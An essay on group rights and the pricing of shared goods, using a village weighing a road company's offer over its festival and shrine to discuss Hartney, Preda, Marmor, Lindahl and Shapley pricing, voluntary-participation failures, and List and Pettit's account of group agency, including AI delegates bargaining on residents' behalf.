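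The main reason to resist corporate rights is value individualism, the view that only individual lives have ultimate value, which Michael Hartney defended in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* (1991). Hartney distinguishes this view from the claim that collective goods, such as a language or a festival, can have only instrumental value. A value individualist can therefore say that singing with her neighbours is part of a good life, while holding that the singing matters because of the people whose lives it is part of.

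Hartney's position is most persuasive when a group's survival conflicts with its members' well-being. He discusses the philosopher Michael McDonald's example of minority children who would do better by assimilating than by keeping their mother tongue, although their assimilation might end the language community. McDonald concludes that the benefit of minority schooling need not go to the children in the classroom. Hartney asks whether the community is supposed to have an interest beyond the combined interests of all its members, or whether some members' interests merely conflict with those of the rest. The second description is uncontroversial and seems to cover the case.

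He adds that a group can end when its members die or when they stop belonging to it, and warns against treating the end of a group like the death of a person. If every villager lost interest in the festival and took up football instead, something would be lost, but nobody would have died. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, gives a related reason for putting individuals first. He suggests that only beings with an irreducible consciousness can be ends in themselves in the primary sense, and groups do not appear to have such a consciousness.

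Hartney concludes that there can be no moral group rights, which goes further than his premise requires. If the villagers' own interests justify a right, and the villagers hold it jointly, the village need not be valuable in itself. Jones points out that most scepticism about group rights assumes the corporate version and largely doesn't apply to collective rights. Boileau (2024) describes the usual liberal position in similar terms, and notes that under it no collective right could justify coercing members into a particular practice.

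Some value individualists accept that a group itself can hold rights. The legal scholar Dwight Newman thinks that groups have interests and rights, but that what ultimately matters is the well-being of individual people. Christian List and Philip Pettit hold a similar view about organised groups. One can therefore accept Hartney's view of what has value without accepting his view of who can hold a right.

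Newman objects that if a right belongs to these 1,000 villagers jointly, a birth or a death changes the holder. Jones replies that cultural groups change all the time, and that this matters little as long as members' interests stay much the same. That is a reasonable answer for a right that people keep, but it is less reassuring for one they sell, because a family that moves to the village the following spring will find that others have already sold it.

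### Preda's case against jointly held rights

Preda (2013) argues in *Group rights and shared interests* that the collective conception cannot work. In her view, shared individual interests support only a set of individual rights or a right of the group as a separate entity.

Preda begins with the idea that an interest too weak to justify a duty when one person has it can justify one when many people share it. This might mean that sharing an interest makes it more important. Defenders of this view draw a comparison with an orchestra, whose players together produce something more than their separate sounds. Preda replies that an orchestra's players have different parts, whereas people with a shared interest are like an orchestra playing a single note, which only gets louder. If a new and weightier interest did emerge, it would belong to the group as such, and the right would be corporate.

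Alternatively, sharing might just mean that more is at stake. Saving many people from paralysis could outweigh saving one person's life, though each of the many stands to lose less. Preda grants that the number of people affected can justify a duty, but she doubts that it produces a right of the proper kind. Interest theorists usually hold that rights come first and explain duties, whereas here the combined benefits justify the duty and the right comes afterward.

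Even if there is a right, Preda sees no reason why the people concerned should hold it jointly. In a class action, it may take many claimants to establish that a company has broken its duty, yet each claimant has her own right. Preda compares joint holding to several people lifting heavy furniture, where each person's effort is necessary. If a city's cyclists held a right to cycle paths in this way, the right would vanish as soon as one of them moved away, which she considers absurd.

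Defenders of joint rights can agree that this would be absurd without accepting the furniture comparison. When two sisters own a house as joint tenants in English law and one dies, the other still owns the whole house. This shows that people can hold something together without each being indispensable. It does not refute Preda, because she is writing about moral rights, which no statute defines.

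Preda's argument about participatory goods is harder to answer. If the good is participation, a right to it must be a right that people participate, and the people who could do so are the group's members. Her example is Irish, which many people in Ireland can speak and have an interest in sustaining, though most use English every day. If these people jointly held a right that Irish speakers speak Irish, those reluctant to speak it would hold a right against themselves, which makes no sense. A group separate from its members could hold such a right, but that would be a corporate right.

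Réaume avoids this problem by directing group rights at outsiders. Preda objects that outsiders cannot supply the good of participating. They can supply money or schools, or leave people in peace, but individuals can have rights to these things. Réaume's argument for giving the right to a group depended on the nature of the participatory good, so it does not apply to these other goods. Preda leaves open that people may jointly hold a right against interference if they are all already engaged in a joint activity. This exception could cover a festival that the whole village attends, but it would not cover a language that most of its speakers rarely use.

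### Marmor on a duty to value things

Marmor has a different doubt, about what such a right could be a right *to*. He thinks people can enjoy a common good only where others share the values that make it good, so a right to the good itself would put others under a duty to value certain things. He considers such a duty conceivable but wrong, because choosing what to value is central to a person's autonomy. A government can reasonably make people pay taxes for a museum, but it should not require them to care about art.

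He therefore denies that either individuals or groups should have a right to culture or solidarity. He is especially firm about groups whose membership is not voluntary. A golf club may be able to require its members to share the values that make golf possible, because they can leave easily, but leaving one's ethnic group is much harder.

People may still have a right not to be shut out of a common good, because exclusion humiliates them. Once the good exists, they may also be entitled to a fair share of some of its benefits. Marmor compares this to friendship, which nobody can demand from a stranger but which gives friends claims on each other. A minority may also be entitled to the material conditions that its culture needs. Marmor doubts that this would help Yiddish culture, because no distinct minority in any liberal country still practises the culture, even where people speak the language.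 A right to Yiddish culture would therefore have to be a right to have people take it up again.

If Marmor is right, nobody can sell a right to the village festival, because nobody has one. The villagers can have rights only to the conditions for holding it, such as access to the land, quiet on feast days and money for repairs. But the company never wanted to own the festival, and if it buys the villagers' rights to the land and to quiet, the festival may end anyway.

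Marmor allows a group to use its own resources to preserve its culture, sometimes against the wishes of members. He thinks tying subsidised schooling to a dress code is much more acceptable than directly pressuring people to obey one. So the village might decide to spend its common funds on the festival, but someone would still need the authority to make that decision on the village's behalf.

### Who signs for the shrine

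The company has 900 acceptances and 60 refusals at any price, and 40 villagers are waiting to see what the others do. What the company has bought depends on who held the right.

If Preda is correct that claims against outsiders are individual, each delegate may sign without the others. The 900 acceptances release the company from what it owed those villagers, but it still owes something to the other 100. If each of them has a claim against anyone who disrupts the festival she attends, the company needs consent from all 100, because any disruption would affect every worshipper. If each has a claim only to a fair share of resources, which is closer to what Preda suggests, the company can pay the 100 for their shares and build the road. A villager who refused at any price would then be compensated against her will.

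If the villagers hold the right jointly, as on the collective conception, none of the 900 acceptances releases the company by itself. Similarly, someone buying a house that two people own jointly needs both owners' signatures. Delegates would be good at collecting signatures, because each could sign on condition that all the others did. This might satisfy the 40 who answered "it depends", but the 60 could still block the deal. To prevent that, the villagers might adopt a rule that two thirds of them can decide for everyone. But they would need a fair way to adopt it, and once they had the rule they would be close to being a group agent.

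If the right is corporate, only the village as a body may sign, so the company has asked the wrong party. The delegates' answers are at most evidence of what villagers want. A council could then sell even if all 1,000 delegates had refused, or refuse even if all had accepted. Jones reports the worry that when moral standing belongs to the group, nobody has to consult its members individually, so their wishes do not even count as overruled. He also reports the fear that group rights strengthen conservative elites, though the same power might equally help a council whose leading families own land along the new road. Newman's safeguard is that a group's claims on its members are legitimate only if they serve those members' interests, but someone independent would have to check that.

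The village may also have no body with authority over the festival. The corporate view might then leave nobody able to sign, and on the choice theory, which Preda prefers, an unorganised village would have no group right in the first place.

One place can involve several of these rights. A villager's weekday visits are hers to give up, but a claim that nobody desecrate the shrine seems not to be hers alone. The Vienna Declaration, a United Nations human rights text of 1993, addresses the sacred sites of religious communities, and Jones thinks a community's right against desecration could only be a group right. He adds that some group rights may be corporate and others collective. The company could therefore need individual signatures for some parts of its contract and a decision by the village for others. The 900 separate acceptances would not amount to such a decision on any of these accounts.

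A legislature could settle the legal question by naming who holds the right. Jones notes that a law can give a group a right it did not have before, and that violating that right may then be morally wrong as well as illegal. Until the law is clear, a careful delegate would sell only what clearly belongs to its principal, such as her weekday visits or her complaint about lorry noise.

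## Can a shared good be priced one person at a time?

Even when the law is clear about who may sign, the parties still have to agree on what each person pays or receives. Households can split the bill for a street lamp, and economists have a theory of how to split it when people value the lamp differently.

### Five households and a common

Suppose five households can rent a meadow as a common for $100 a month. It is worth $40 a month to the first household, $30 to the second, $20 to the third and $10 to each of the other two. The total is $110, so the meadow is worth renting. But if the households split the rent equally, the last two would each pay $20 for something worth $10 to them, so they would refuse.

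The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that each person should pay a personalised price, set by what the good is worth to them. The simplest way to apply his idea here is to charge every household the same fraction of what the good is worth to it, about 91 cents for every dollar.

| Household | Value | Charge if all are honest | Charge if the fifth reports 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40 | $36.36 | $40 |
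| Second | $30 | $27.27 | $30 |
| Third | $20 | $18.18 | $20 |
| Fourth | $10 | $9.09 | $10 |
| Fifth | $10 | $9.09 | $0 |

When all five are honest, every household gains a little and the meadow stays in one piece. Lindahl's full scheme also settles how large the common should be. Each household faces its own price per acre, unlike shoppers in an ordinary market, who all face the same price for bread and buy different amounts. The prices are right when all five households want the same number of acres and together cover the cost.

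A central office doesn't have to calculate these prices. *Bargaining over Public Goods* describes a procedure in which people exchange offers and counter-offers on their personalised prices, and make a separate decision about how much of the good to produce. In a simple model, the results get closer to Lindahl's as the cost of bargaining approaches zero. Delegates are supposed to reduce this cost, so the result is very encouraging for their supporters.

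The last column of the table shows the weakness. If the fifth household reports that the meadow is worth nothing to it, the reported values still add up to $100, so the others rent it anyway. The fifth household then gets a $10 benefit without paying, whereas an honest report would have left it only 91 cents better off. The fourth household can reason the same way. If both report 0, the reported total is $90, nobody rents the meadow, and all five miss out on the benefit.

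Different rules can remove this temptation. According to *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker designed schemes around 1980 that lead to Lindahl's result even when everyone acts selfishly. Once participants settle on the messages they send, nobody can gain by changing hers while the others keep theirs. But this guarantee covers only people who take part.

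### Three speakers of one language

The meadow is an easy case because each household can say what the meadow is worth to it without asking about the others. The value of a language is harder to calculate because each speaker's benefit depends on who else speaks it, but this does not by itself prevent people from dividing that value.

Suppose three people speak a language. If all three keep speaking it, each gets a benefit of 10, for a total of 30. If only two do, each gets 4. A lone speaker gets 0. When one of the three gives up the language, the total falls from 30 to 8, a loss of 22. She loses 10 of that, and the other two lose 12 between them.

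If her delegate considered only her interests, it would count only the 10 that the language is worth to her. Suppose she is offered a job abroad that is worth 15 to her but would end her use of the language. She gains 5 by going, while the others lose 12. They can therefore pay her something between 5 and 12 to stay, and all three will be better off than if she left. If the job were worth more than 22 to her, they could not gain by paying her enough to stay, because her net gain from leaving would exceed their loss of 12.

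The three might also want a general rule for sharing the 30. They can't credit each speaker with everything that would be lost if she left, because that is 22 for each of them, or 66 in total. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule, now called the Shapley value, that avoids this problem. It credits each speaker with what she adds when the speakers join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. The first to arrive adds 0, the second 8 and the third 22. Each speaker is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each receives (0 + 8 + 22) / 3, which is 10.

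The rule also works when the speakers differ. Suppose one of them, Ana, is the only fluent speaker, and the other two cannot hold a conversation without her. Ana's arrival now adds about 12.67 on average across the six possible orders, and each of the others' adds about 8.67. Each speaker still gets 10 from the conversations, so the other two would each owe Ana about 1.33.

Delegates could use the same approach for the 40 villagers who said their answer depended on everybody else. A delegate would report a list of values, such as $500 if 100 people still come to the festival and $3,000 if 900 do. The list gets unmanageable if it matters exactly who comes, because 20 people can form more than a million groups. Software could probably work with a rough estimate, though.

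This partly answers Taylor, but only on the milder reading of his thesis, in which every benefit still goes to some individual. The calculation gives each of the three speakers a share even though their benefits depend on one another. A person who thinks that part of a language's value belongs to no individual speaker would reject the example's first step, which treats the whole value as benefits to three people. The Shapley value is also only a proposal for dividing the 30, so any of the three can still reject her share and threaten to leave unless she gets more.

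### The developer and the bargaining club

Krier imagines a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. Today the result depends on who has more influence with the planning authority. In his system, the developer's agent must find the price at which every homeowner would agree. If the homeowners care enough about the character of their neighbourhood, the price will be too high and the developer will give up. Otherwise the developer compensates them and builds.

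One homeowner could hold up the deal for everyone by demanding an absurd price. To prevent this, Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the least she would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. If the deal goes through, everyone receives the same clearing price. Krier argues that this gives members a reason to be honest, because a member who exaggerates risks losing the deal and does not increase her own payment.

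Whether that is true depends on how the club sets the clearing price, which Krier doesn't specify. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer can afford $120,000. If everyone must agree and everyone gets the same amount, the price has to be $30,000 each. But any member could raise the price to $40,000 each by exaggerating and entering that figure, and the developer could still just afford it. The club could prevent this by averaging the three answers and paying $20,000 each, but the third homeowner would then get less than she said she needed. The club could also ask the developer to name a price that the members' answers cannot change. Members could then safely answer honestly, but one sincere refusal would block the building.

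Krier further suggests that people who repeatedly name absurd prices might lose voting weight or pay a regular tax on the price they claim. The tax resembles a scheme associated with the economist Arnold Harberger, in which owners pay tax on the value they declare for their property. At a rate of 1%, a homeowner who says she wants $10 million to accept the building would owe $100,000 a year. The tax should discourage bluffing, but a sincere objector would pay just as much as a bluffer, and the 60 villagers who refused the road company at any price named no figure to tax.

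The other safeguard goes further by making any group that vetoes a project compensate the people who lose out. Krier points out that blocking a building also harms people who never hear about it, for example through higher rents, and he wants agents to add up these losses and charge them to the group. This seems fair to would-be tenants, but it means the group has to buy a right to refuse that it used to hold. Suppose the road past the shrine would save travellers $2 million, and the villagers can raise only $1 million. If they must pay $2 million to refuse, they can't refuse, however much they would have wanted for their consent.

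### Prices for some things and votes for others

Krier would settle some community matters, such as neighbourhood character, by equal votes, and says that agents could switch between prices and votes depending on the issue. But the developer's agent was also pricing neighbourhood character, in a dispute that he says would become "a simple matter of economics".

Krier does not explain who would choose the mode, and the choice can decide the result. The 60 villagers who could block the road under unanimous consent would easily lose a vote. The democratic mode protects poor villagers from rich ones, but it can leave a minority with less protection than the market would.

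The club and the vote both add group decisions, because separate bargains are not enough. The club adds less. Its members keep their own property, joining is voluntary, and the group decides only the price. Still, it needs rules about who belongs and how to combine members' answers, and no pair of delegates could set those rules for everyone else. A vote goes much further because it binds the people who lose. Someone must first decide who may vote, on what question, and how large a majority is enough.

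Krier could accept all this and say that he has only ever opposed slow and clumsy group procedures. He imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and naming one price for a factory's pollution. His real disagreement with people who want a group agent may be about whether such a coalition can speak for a community, or whether only a body that outlasts the deal can.

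Krier's exception for things that cannot be priced, such as catastrophic weapons, comes with no test for deciding what else belongs on the list.

### The advantage of staying out

Krier considers it crucial that institutions such as the bargaining club can be voluntary. But freedom to stay out can make a bargain fail even when there are no transaction costs. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier accounts of Coase's theorem overlooked what "voluntary" means. Each person first decides independently whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain with one another.

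A small example shows the difficulty. Three households would each get $10 of value a month from a meadow that rents for $15 a month. Any two could split the rent and still benefit, but they couldn't keep the third from using the meadow. Each household decides separately whether to come to a meeting, and those who come split the rent.

What a household gains by attending depends on how many of the other two come. If neither comes, its attendance makes no difference. If exactly one comes, its attendance gets the meadow rented, and it gains $2.50, the $10 benefit less its $7.50 share. If both come, they would have rented the meadow anyway, so attending only costs it $5. Suppose each of the others comes with a probability of one half. The chance that exactly one comes is then a half, and the chance that both come is a quarter. Attending brings an expected gain of $1.25 and an expected cost of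 $1.25, so the household does equally well either way and might as well toss a coin too. If all three do this, they rent the meadow only half the time, though it is worth twice its price.

Adding a fourth household makes the group less likely to rent the meadow. The meadow is now worth $40 to the group and still costs $15, but by the same calculation, each household attends with a probability of about 31%, and the group rents the meadow only about 37% of the time. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, summarises Dixit and Olson's model in the same way, saying that when people randomise like this, the chance of an efficient result falls as the group grows.

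Two of the three households may instead somehow become the expected payers. Each will then take part, because the meadow depends on it, and the third will enjoy the meadow without paying. Dixit and Olson find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but they add that the efficient one disappears with even very small transaction costs. This finding is awkward for delegates, since software can make those costs small but probably not zero.

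Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, report two objections. The first is that a defender of Coase could say his theorem assumes clear property rights, including the right to exclude people, which nobody has over an open meadow. The second is that it is unclear why people would fail to coordinate on one of the good outcomes. Delegates strengthen the second objection. Krier describes them as a coordination device that lets people act on shared signals. For example, a public lottery to choose the two payers would solve the three households' problem.

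Ellingsen and Paltseva therefore look for a case that neither objection covers. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the cost, each family gains 8. But suppose one family refuses to negotiate until the other has bought a cable, and then pays half of what access is worth to them. The buyer would gain 4 from the good cable and 5 from the poor one, so it buys the poor one. The family that waited gains 10, which is more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating. A public lottery could decide which family waits, but the other would still buy the poor cable.

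The total gain is 15 instead of 16, so the waste is small. The example also assumes that a family can refuse to hear any offer, and that a family that refuses cannot make an offer of its own. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider the second assumption debatable. Their later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, uses a different model of negotiation and finds that two parties always reach an efficient deal, but that with more than two, voluntary participation can still make every stable outcome inefficient. A village has far more than two parties, and a delegate could follow an instruction to ignore all messages until spring more reliably than a person could.

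Binding contracts do not guarantee success either. In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray and Vohra (2001) assume that everyone has all the relevant information and can make binding agreements. They find that everyone joins together to provide a public good only in some cases.

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, ran Dixit and Olson's two stages as an experiment with real people. The results fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the model predicted, especially in larger groups. People may come to meetings out of habit or a sense of fairness, and a delegate that calculates only its principal's advantage might lose that gain in efficiency.

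A Pareto-efficient rule for sharing costs can be counterproductive if people can opt out. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* compares such rules with a collection to which participants give what they like. The collection is inefficient when everyone must take part, but when participation is voluntary, it may attract more people and provide more of the good. Dixit and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion, which many supporters of private bargaining hoped to avoid.

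### Values that only their owners know

In Dixit and Olson's argument, groups fail because people stay away. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that a large group can also fail because its members know things about themselves that others do not.

Suppose 1,000 villagers could protect their festival by paying $2 million for a bypass. Half of them value this at $5,000 each and half at $1,000, but nobody can tell which villagers are which. The total value is $3 million, which is more than the bypass costs, so they should pay. If bills are proportional to the values villagers report, someone who honestly reports $5,000 might expect to pay about $3,300. If she reports $1,000 instead, her bill falls to under $700, and her answer alone will almost never decide whether the village builds the bypass.

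To keep her honest, the village must charge her hardly more than it charges someone who reports $1,000. But it can't charge that person more than $1,000, or he will withdraw. It can therefore collect only about $1 million, half of what it needs. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that every possible procedure has this problem if people may decline to take part, the group must cover its own costs, and each member's influence shrinks as the group grows. When the cost per person is higher than the lowest value a member might place on the good, the chance of success falls towards zero as the group grows. The five households with their meadow are partly protected by their small number, because a household that lies could easily lose the meadow.

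When the road company needs everyone's consent, the incentive is reversed, and each villager gains by claiming to care more than she does. Hurwicz and Walker's schemes don't avoid the problem, because they lead to the right result only if participants can find messages that fit together, which is hard when they know little about one another.

Delegates would not automatically help. If a villager tells her loyal delegate that she values the festival at $5,000, it has the same reason as she does to report $1,000. The village could require delegates to prove that they report what they were told, but the villager could then mislead her own delegate. People would have a stronger reason to pay if the village could exclude those who don't. It could do this for a concert by selling tickets, but it is much harder to stop someone from hearing a language in the street.

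### What prices could miss if everyone were honest

All of these failures come from incentives. The meadow has a definite value to each household in every case, and the group would get the meadow if everyone came to the meeting and told the truth. The failures are good reasons for a village to use taxes or a binding vote, but they are no reason to think that the festival's value cannot be broken down into individual benefits. Taylor's argument, if it works, would apply even to 1,000 perfectly honest villagers.

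Honest prices also have problems. Krier mentions the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. He also notes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. A delegate may therefore have two truthful answers when asked what the shrine is worth to its principal, and both may depend on how much money she has. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct for the endowment effect or represent it faithfully.

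Ferdman (2017), in *Why the intrinsic value of public goods matters*, raises a different objection about public goods that only some citizens want, such as minority languages, national parks and basic science. A common proposal is to fund these goods in proportion to demand. If 80% of citizens prefer the humanities and 20% prefer bicycle lanes, the humanities get 80% of the money and bicycle lanes get 20%.

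Pricing a shared good one person at a time can fail a small group even when all its members are honest. Imagine a town that gives each of its 1,000 residents $1,000 to spend on shared goods. The 30 speakers of a minority language have $30,000 between them, but a language teacher costs $50,000. Ferdman considers asking the majority to be more generous, but doubts that this can be a principle. Such a principle would also require the majority to pay for people whose purpose in life is to count blades of grass, an example she takes from the philosopher John Rawls.

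She concludes that a society should also ask what a good is worth in itself, judged by what it contributes to a flourishing life, which includes knowledge, achievement and loving relationships. The philosopher Michael Kessler, whose reply she discusses, objects that something can have this kind of value without giving the state a duty to pay for it. Governments do not subsidise friendship, for example, although it is valuable. Citizens will also disagree about what flourishing requires, so someone would need the authority to decide.

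Ferdman's argument is compatible with delegates being able to measure every resident's wishes accurately, but she denies that the total should settle the matter. A town could therefore use delegates to find out what people want and still decide in a public debate to give the language more than its share.

### What the trials with AI agents have tested

The results about public goods come from models and from an experiment designed before anyone had a capable AI delegate. Agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* traded only private belongings, such as a snowboard, that benefited only the buyer. No agent had to decide whether to join a group, so the trial gives no evidence about free riding.

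A similar, inexpensive trial could address the question. Anthropic could offer the same employees a shared coffee machine that costs more than any of them would pay alone. Each agent would know how much its employee wanted the machine, and could understate that value or stay out of the negotiation. The organisers could then compare the result with what the employees would have paid, and see whether the agents did better than people do. They could repeat the trial with larger groups, where the theory predicts the most trouble. A coffee machine is only a convergent good, so even complete success would not show whether delegates could bargain over a festival.

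## The case for a group agent

The road company would find it easier to negotiate with the village than with 1,000 villagers. A council could give one answer, and the company would know whom to hold to it. But this helps only if the council's answer is also the village's, and it isn't obvious that a village can have an answer of its own. Some philosophers think it can, and they call such a village a group agent.

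### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit (2011) argue that companies, churches and states really are agents, so it isn't just loose talk to say that a company wants something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, to be an agent a group must form beliefs and aims, act on them, and keep them reasonably consistent with one another and with the world. A crowd at a bus stop does none of this, but a village council might. For example, the council reads an engineer's report and concludes that lorries would crack the shrine's walls. It wants the walls to last, so it tells its lawyer to object. If a second report shows that the walls are safe, the council withdraws the objection or finds another reason for it.

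These conditions don't require a group to feel anything. A robot could also meet them and be an agent, though it would have no rights. List and Pettit think that to count as a person as well, an agent must be able to take on and honour obligations to others. The company needs anyone it signs a contract with to have this ability.

The philosopher Peter French explains how the acts of individuals become the act of a group. He separates aggregates, such as the crowd at the bus stop, from conglomerates, such as an army or a university faculty, which have offices, rules and decision procedures. Suppose three councillors vote against the road at a properly called meeting. One hates lorries, one owns land along the other route, and one prays at the shrine every day. Because they voted at a properly called meeting, the council has refused, whatever their motives. It would still be the same council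 if all three retired next year. French concludes that such organisations are full moral persons with the same rights as anyone else. List and Pettit do not go that far, and a village can sign a contract without being a full moral person.

Some groups act together without any formal organization. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gives the example of two people who have agreed to take a walk together. Neither may simply turn down a side street, and if one does, the other has a right to object. Gilbert calls this a joint commitment, meaning one that the parties make together and that neither can cancel alone. The villagers may have such a commitment to their festival even if they have never voted on it. In that case, 900 of them could not cancel it by signing with the company, because the other 100 have not released them. But unless the villagers have agreed on a way to end the commitment,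 each of them has a veto, which makes it harder for them to change course than it would be for a council.

### Three villagers vote on the road

List and Pettit show why a group's position cannot simply be whatever most of its members think. Suppose three villagers must answer three questions about the road.

| | The road would harm the shrine | If it would, we must refuse | We must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
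| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each villager is consistent. B expects harm but thinks the money would make up for it. C would refuse a harmful road but thinks this one is harmless. Yet a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and Pettit named the general version the discursive dilemma.

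A body that makes promises can't live with the contradiction, though three neighbours chatting over a fence can. In March, the village might tell a heritage fund that the road would harm the shrine, and receive $50,000 for repairs. In April it might promise the pilgrims that it will refuse anything harmful, and in June it might accept the road. A majority would have supported every step, but the fund and the pilgrims would think that the village had broken its word, and the company might wonder whether the village would stand by the June vote.

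The village can avoid this only by overruling a majority somewhere:

- It can vote on the two premises and accept what follows. It then refuses the road, although two of the three villagers think it need not.
- It can vote on the harm and on the refusal. It then has to drop the rule that harm requires refusal, which two of the three accept.
- It can vote on the rule and on the refusal. It then has to treat the road as harmless, which two of the three deny.

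List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. When questions are linked in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, count all members alike, treat all questions alike, and always give complete and consistent answers. A group that needs consistent answers must give up at least one of the other conditions. Most often it gives some questions priority over others. It could also hold a trial vote, look for contradictions, and discuss which answer to drop.

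Voting on the premises lets the village give reasons for its decision, but it also rewards dishonesty. If B cares only about getting the road built, she can pretend to believe it is harmless, a strategy a delegate could work out instantly. A majority then rejects the first premise, and the village no longer has to refuse.

Sceptics about group agency hold, as the philosopher Jan Narveson puts it, that "only individuals can make decisions". The village example counts somewhat against this view. If the village votes on the premises, its refusal depends entirely on the three villagers' answers, but only one of them thinks that it must refuse. A sceptic can still say that three individuals chose a procedure and are following it. That may be true, but the company has to know the procedure to find out what the village will do, and can't just ask what most villagers want.

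### What a council can do that separate contracts cannot

A group agent can refuse an offer on behalf of everyone. Suppose the festival is worth $5,000 to each of the 1,000 villagers, or $5 million in total, and it will end if more than 500 of them stop coming. The company offers each villager $10 to stay away. If a villager expects almost everyone else to refuse, she should refuse too, because accepting would mean giving up $5,000 for $10. But if she expects at least 501 others to accept, she should take the $10, because the festival will end whatever she does. If every villager expects this, the company can end a $5 million festival for $10,000, even though nobody has misjudged its worth or bargained badly. A council that decided for everyone would have no reason to accept less than $5 million.

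A group agent can also hold a position while individual opinions shift. If 520 villagers oppose the road in spring and 480 in autumn, the result of a daily poll would flip. A council can reject the road in spring and keep to that decision until a set date or until the facts change. This also helps the company, which can plan another route.

Finally, a group agent can bind people who join later. Suppose that 3% of the villagers die or move away each year and newcomers replace them. If the company's contracts are with individuals, fewer than half of the people who signed will still live there after 23 years, and the newcomers will have promised nothing. A contract with the village would stay in force. Under property law, some promises about a field similarly bind whoever buys it, but no such device exists for a promise to hold a festival, which isn't attached to any property.

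Anyone who accepts this argument can still deny that the village matters apart from the villagers. List and Pettit deny it themselves. They are value individualists, so on their view a council is valuable because of what it does for people. They would give organised groups only those rights that benefit individuals, and fewer rights than a human being has, but would not reduce the groups' responsibilities in the same way.

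The legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović holds almost the opposite combination of views. He thinks some groups have value of their own, namely national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, but he excludes companies and trade unions. Few people would mourn a company, a clear case of a group agent, for its own sake, but people do mourn languages, whose speakers usually have no organisation. The case for a group agent is therefore weakest for some of the goods people most want to protect.

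### Could a protocol do the same work?

A supporter of personal AI delegates has a good reply to the $10 offer. The delegates could promise one another that none will accept less than $5,000 unless the others release it from the promise. Software could collect 1,000 such promises in seconds and might be able to enforce them. The villagers would then refuse as a group without a council, using only contracts between individuals.

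This works as long as the company makes the offer the delegates expected. Suppose the company instead proposes a tunnel under the shrine, or offers to close the road on feast days. The delegates then have to decide whether a tunnel would do harm, whether that sort of harm matters, and whether to accept. If the protocol counts their answers question by question, it can produce the same contradiction as the three villagers did. It therefore needs a rule for keeping its answers consistent, a record of its statements to other people, a rule about newcomers, and a way to change these rules.

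Once the protocol has all of this, it forms positions, keeps them consistent, acts on them and takes on obligations. By List and Pettit's test, the villagers and their protocol would together be a group agent, with software in place of a council's clerk and meeting room. The reply therefore shows that the villagers can do without a council, but not that they can do without a group agent. How to hold a group of people and machines responsible is an open question. The first talk at the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* was about whether a group agent made up of humans and AI could be to blame for anything.

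Villagers won't always need a full group agent. Krier's coalition of residents near a polluting factory does a single job and can then dissolve. That seems adequate for smoke, since each resident mainly wants less of it or some compensation, but not for a festival, because the villagers will have to answer new proposals about it for as long as it continues.

### Groups with no procedure and no clear edge

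Preda (2012), in *Group Rights and Group Agency*, argues that a right-holder needs only a limited kind of agency. She thinks groups can have it, and can make choices that do not reduce to individual choices, if they are organised around a coherent decision-making procedure. Ethnic and linguistic groups usually have no such procedure, so on her view the speakers of a language may have rights connected with it, but the group has none.

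Claire and the other French speakers in her city could found an association. It would be a group agent, but not the French-speaking community itself. If 800 of the 20,000 speakers join, the association can promise to run a school, but it can't promise that the other 19,200 will speak French to their children. Nor can it accept money on their behalf unless a law gives it a mandate. Gilbert's joint commitments don't solve this problem. The villagers have arguably committed to one another to hold their festival, but most French speakers have made no commitment to keep speaking French.

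Preda's requirement comes from the theory that a right is a power to choose. A rival theory holds that rights protect interests, and on that theory a language community might have claims even if it cannot act. The philosopher Keith Graham says that a group need not be a moral agent for others to treat it unjustly. If he is right, somebody else would have to bargain for the community.

Many groups also have no clear boundary. Waldron (2002), in *Taking Group Rights Carefully*, sees no logical difficulty in group rights, but says that anyone who claims them must first identify distinct communities. Even the village may fail this test. Suppose 1,200 people who grew up there and moved away come back every year for the festival. If they count, the group has 2,200 members, and the 900 villagers who accepted the company's money are no longer a majority. It may also be unclear whether to count a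 hamlet across the river that has its own procession, or families who arrived last year and follow another religion. The village can't settle who belongs by a vote, because it would first have to decide who may vote.

Giving a group standing can also help to create it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kukathas and Waldron, among others, for this worry. A legislature that believes it is recognising an existing people may in fact be drawing a line through a population that blends into its neighbours. *Reflections on Culture and Cultural Rights* (2016) reports an argument that the fixed, timeless identity some groups present to courts comes from the language of rights, not from a fixed culture that existed beforehand. In *The Claims of Culture* (2002), the political theorist Seyla Benhabib argues that outsiders tend to see a culture as a single whole, while its members disagree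 about what it is. A council that speaks for "the tradition" may turn one side of such a disagreement into the official version.

Townsend raises a similar question about organised groups in an article about Pettit, who rejects the idea that a mysterious force brings a group to life and says that corporate persons are "made, not born". Townsend asks who makes them. In the village, if the residents set up the council themselves, they must already have had a way of acting together. If the company or the government sets up the council, that founder can choose the members and the rules to get the answer it wants.

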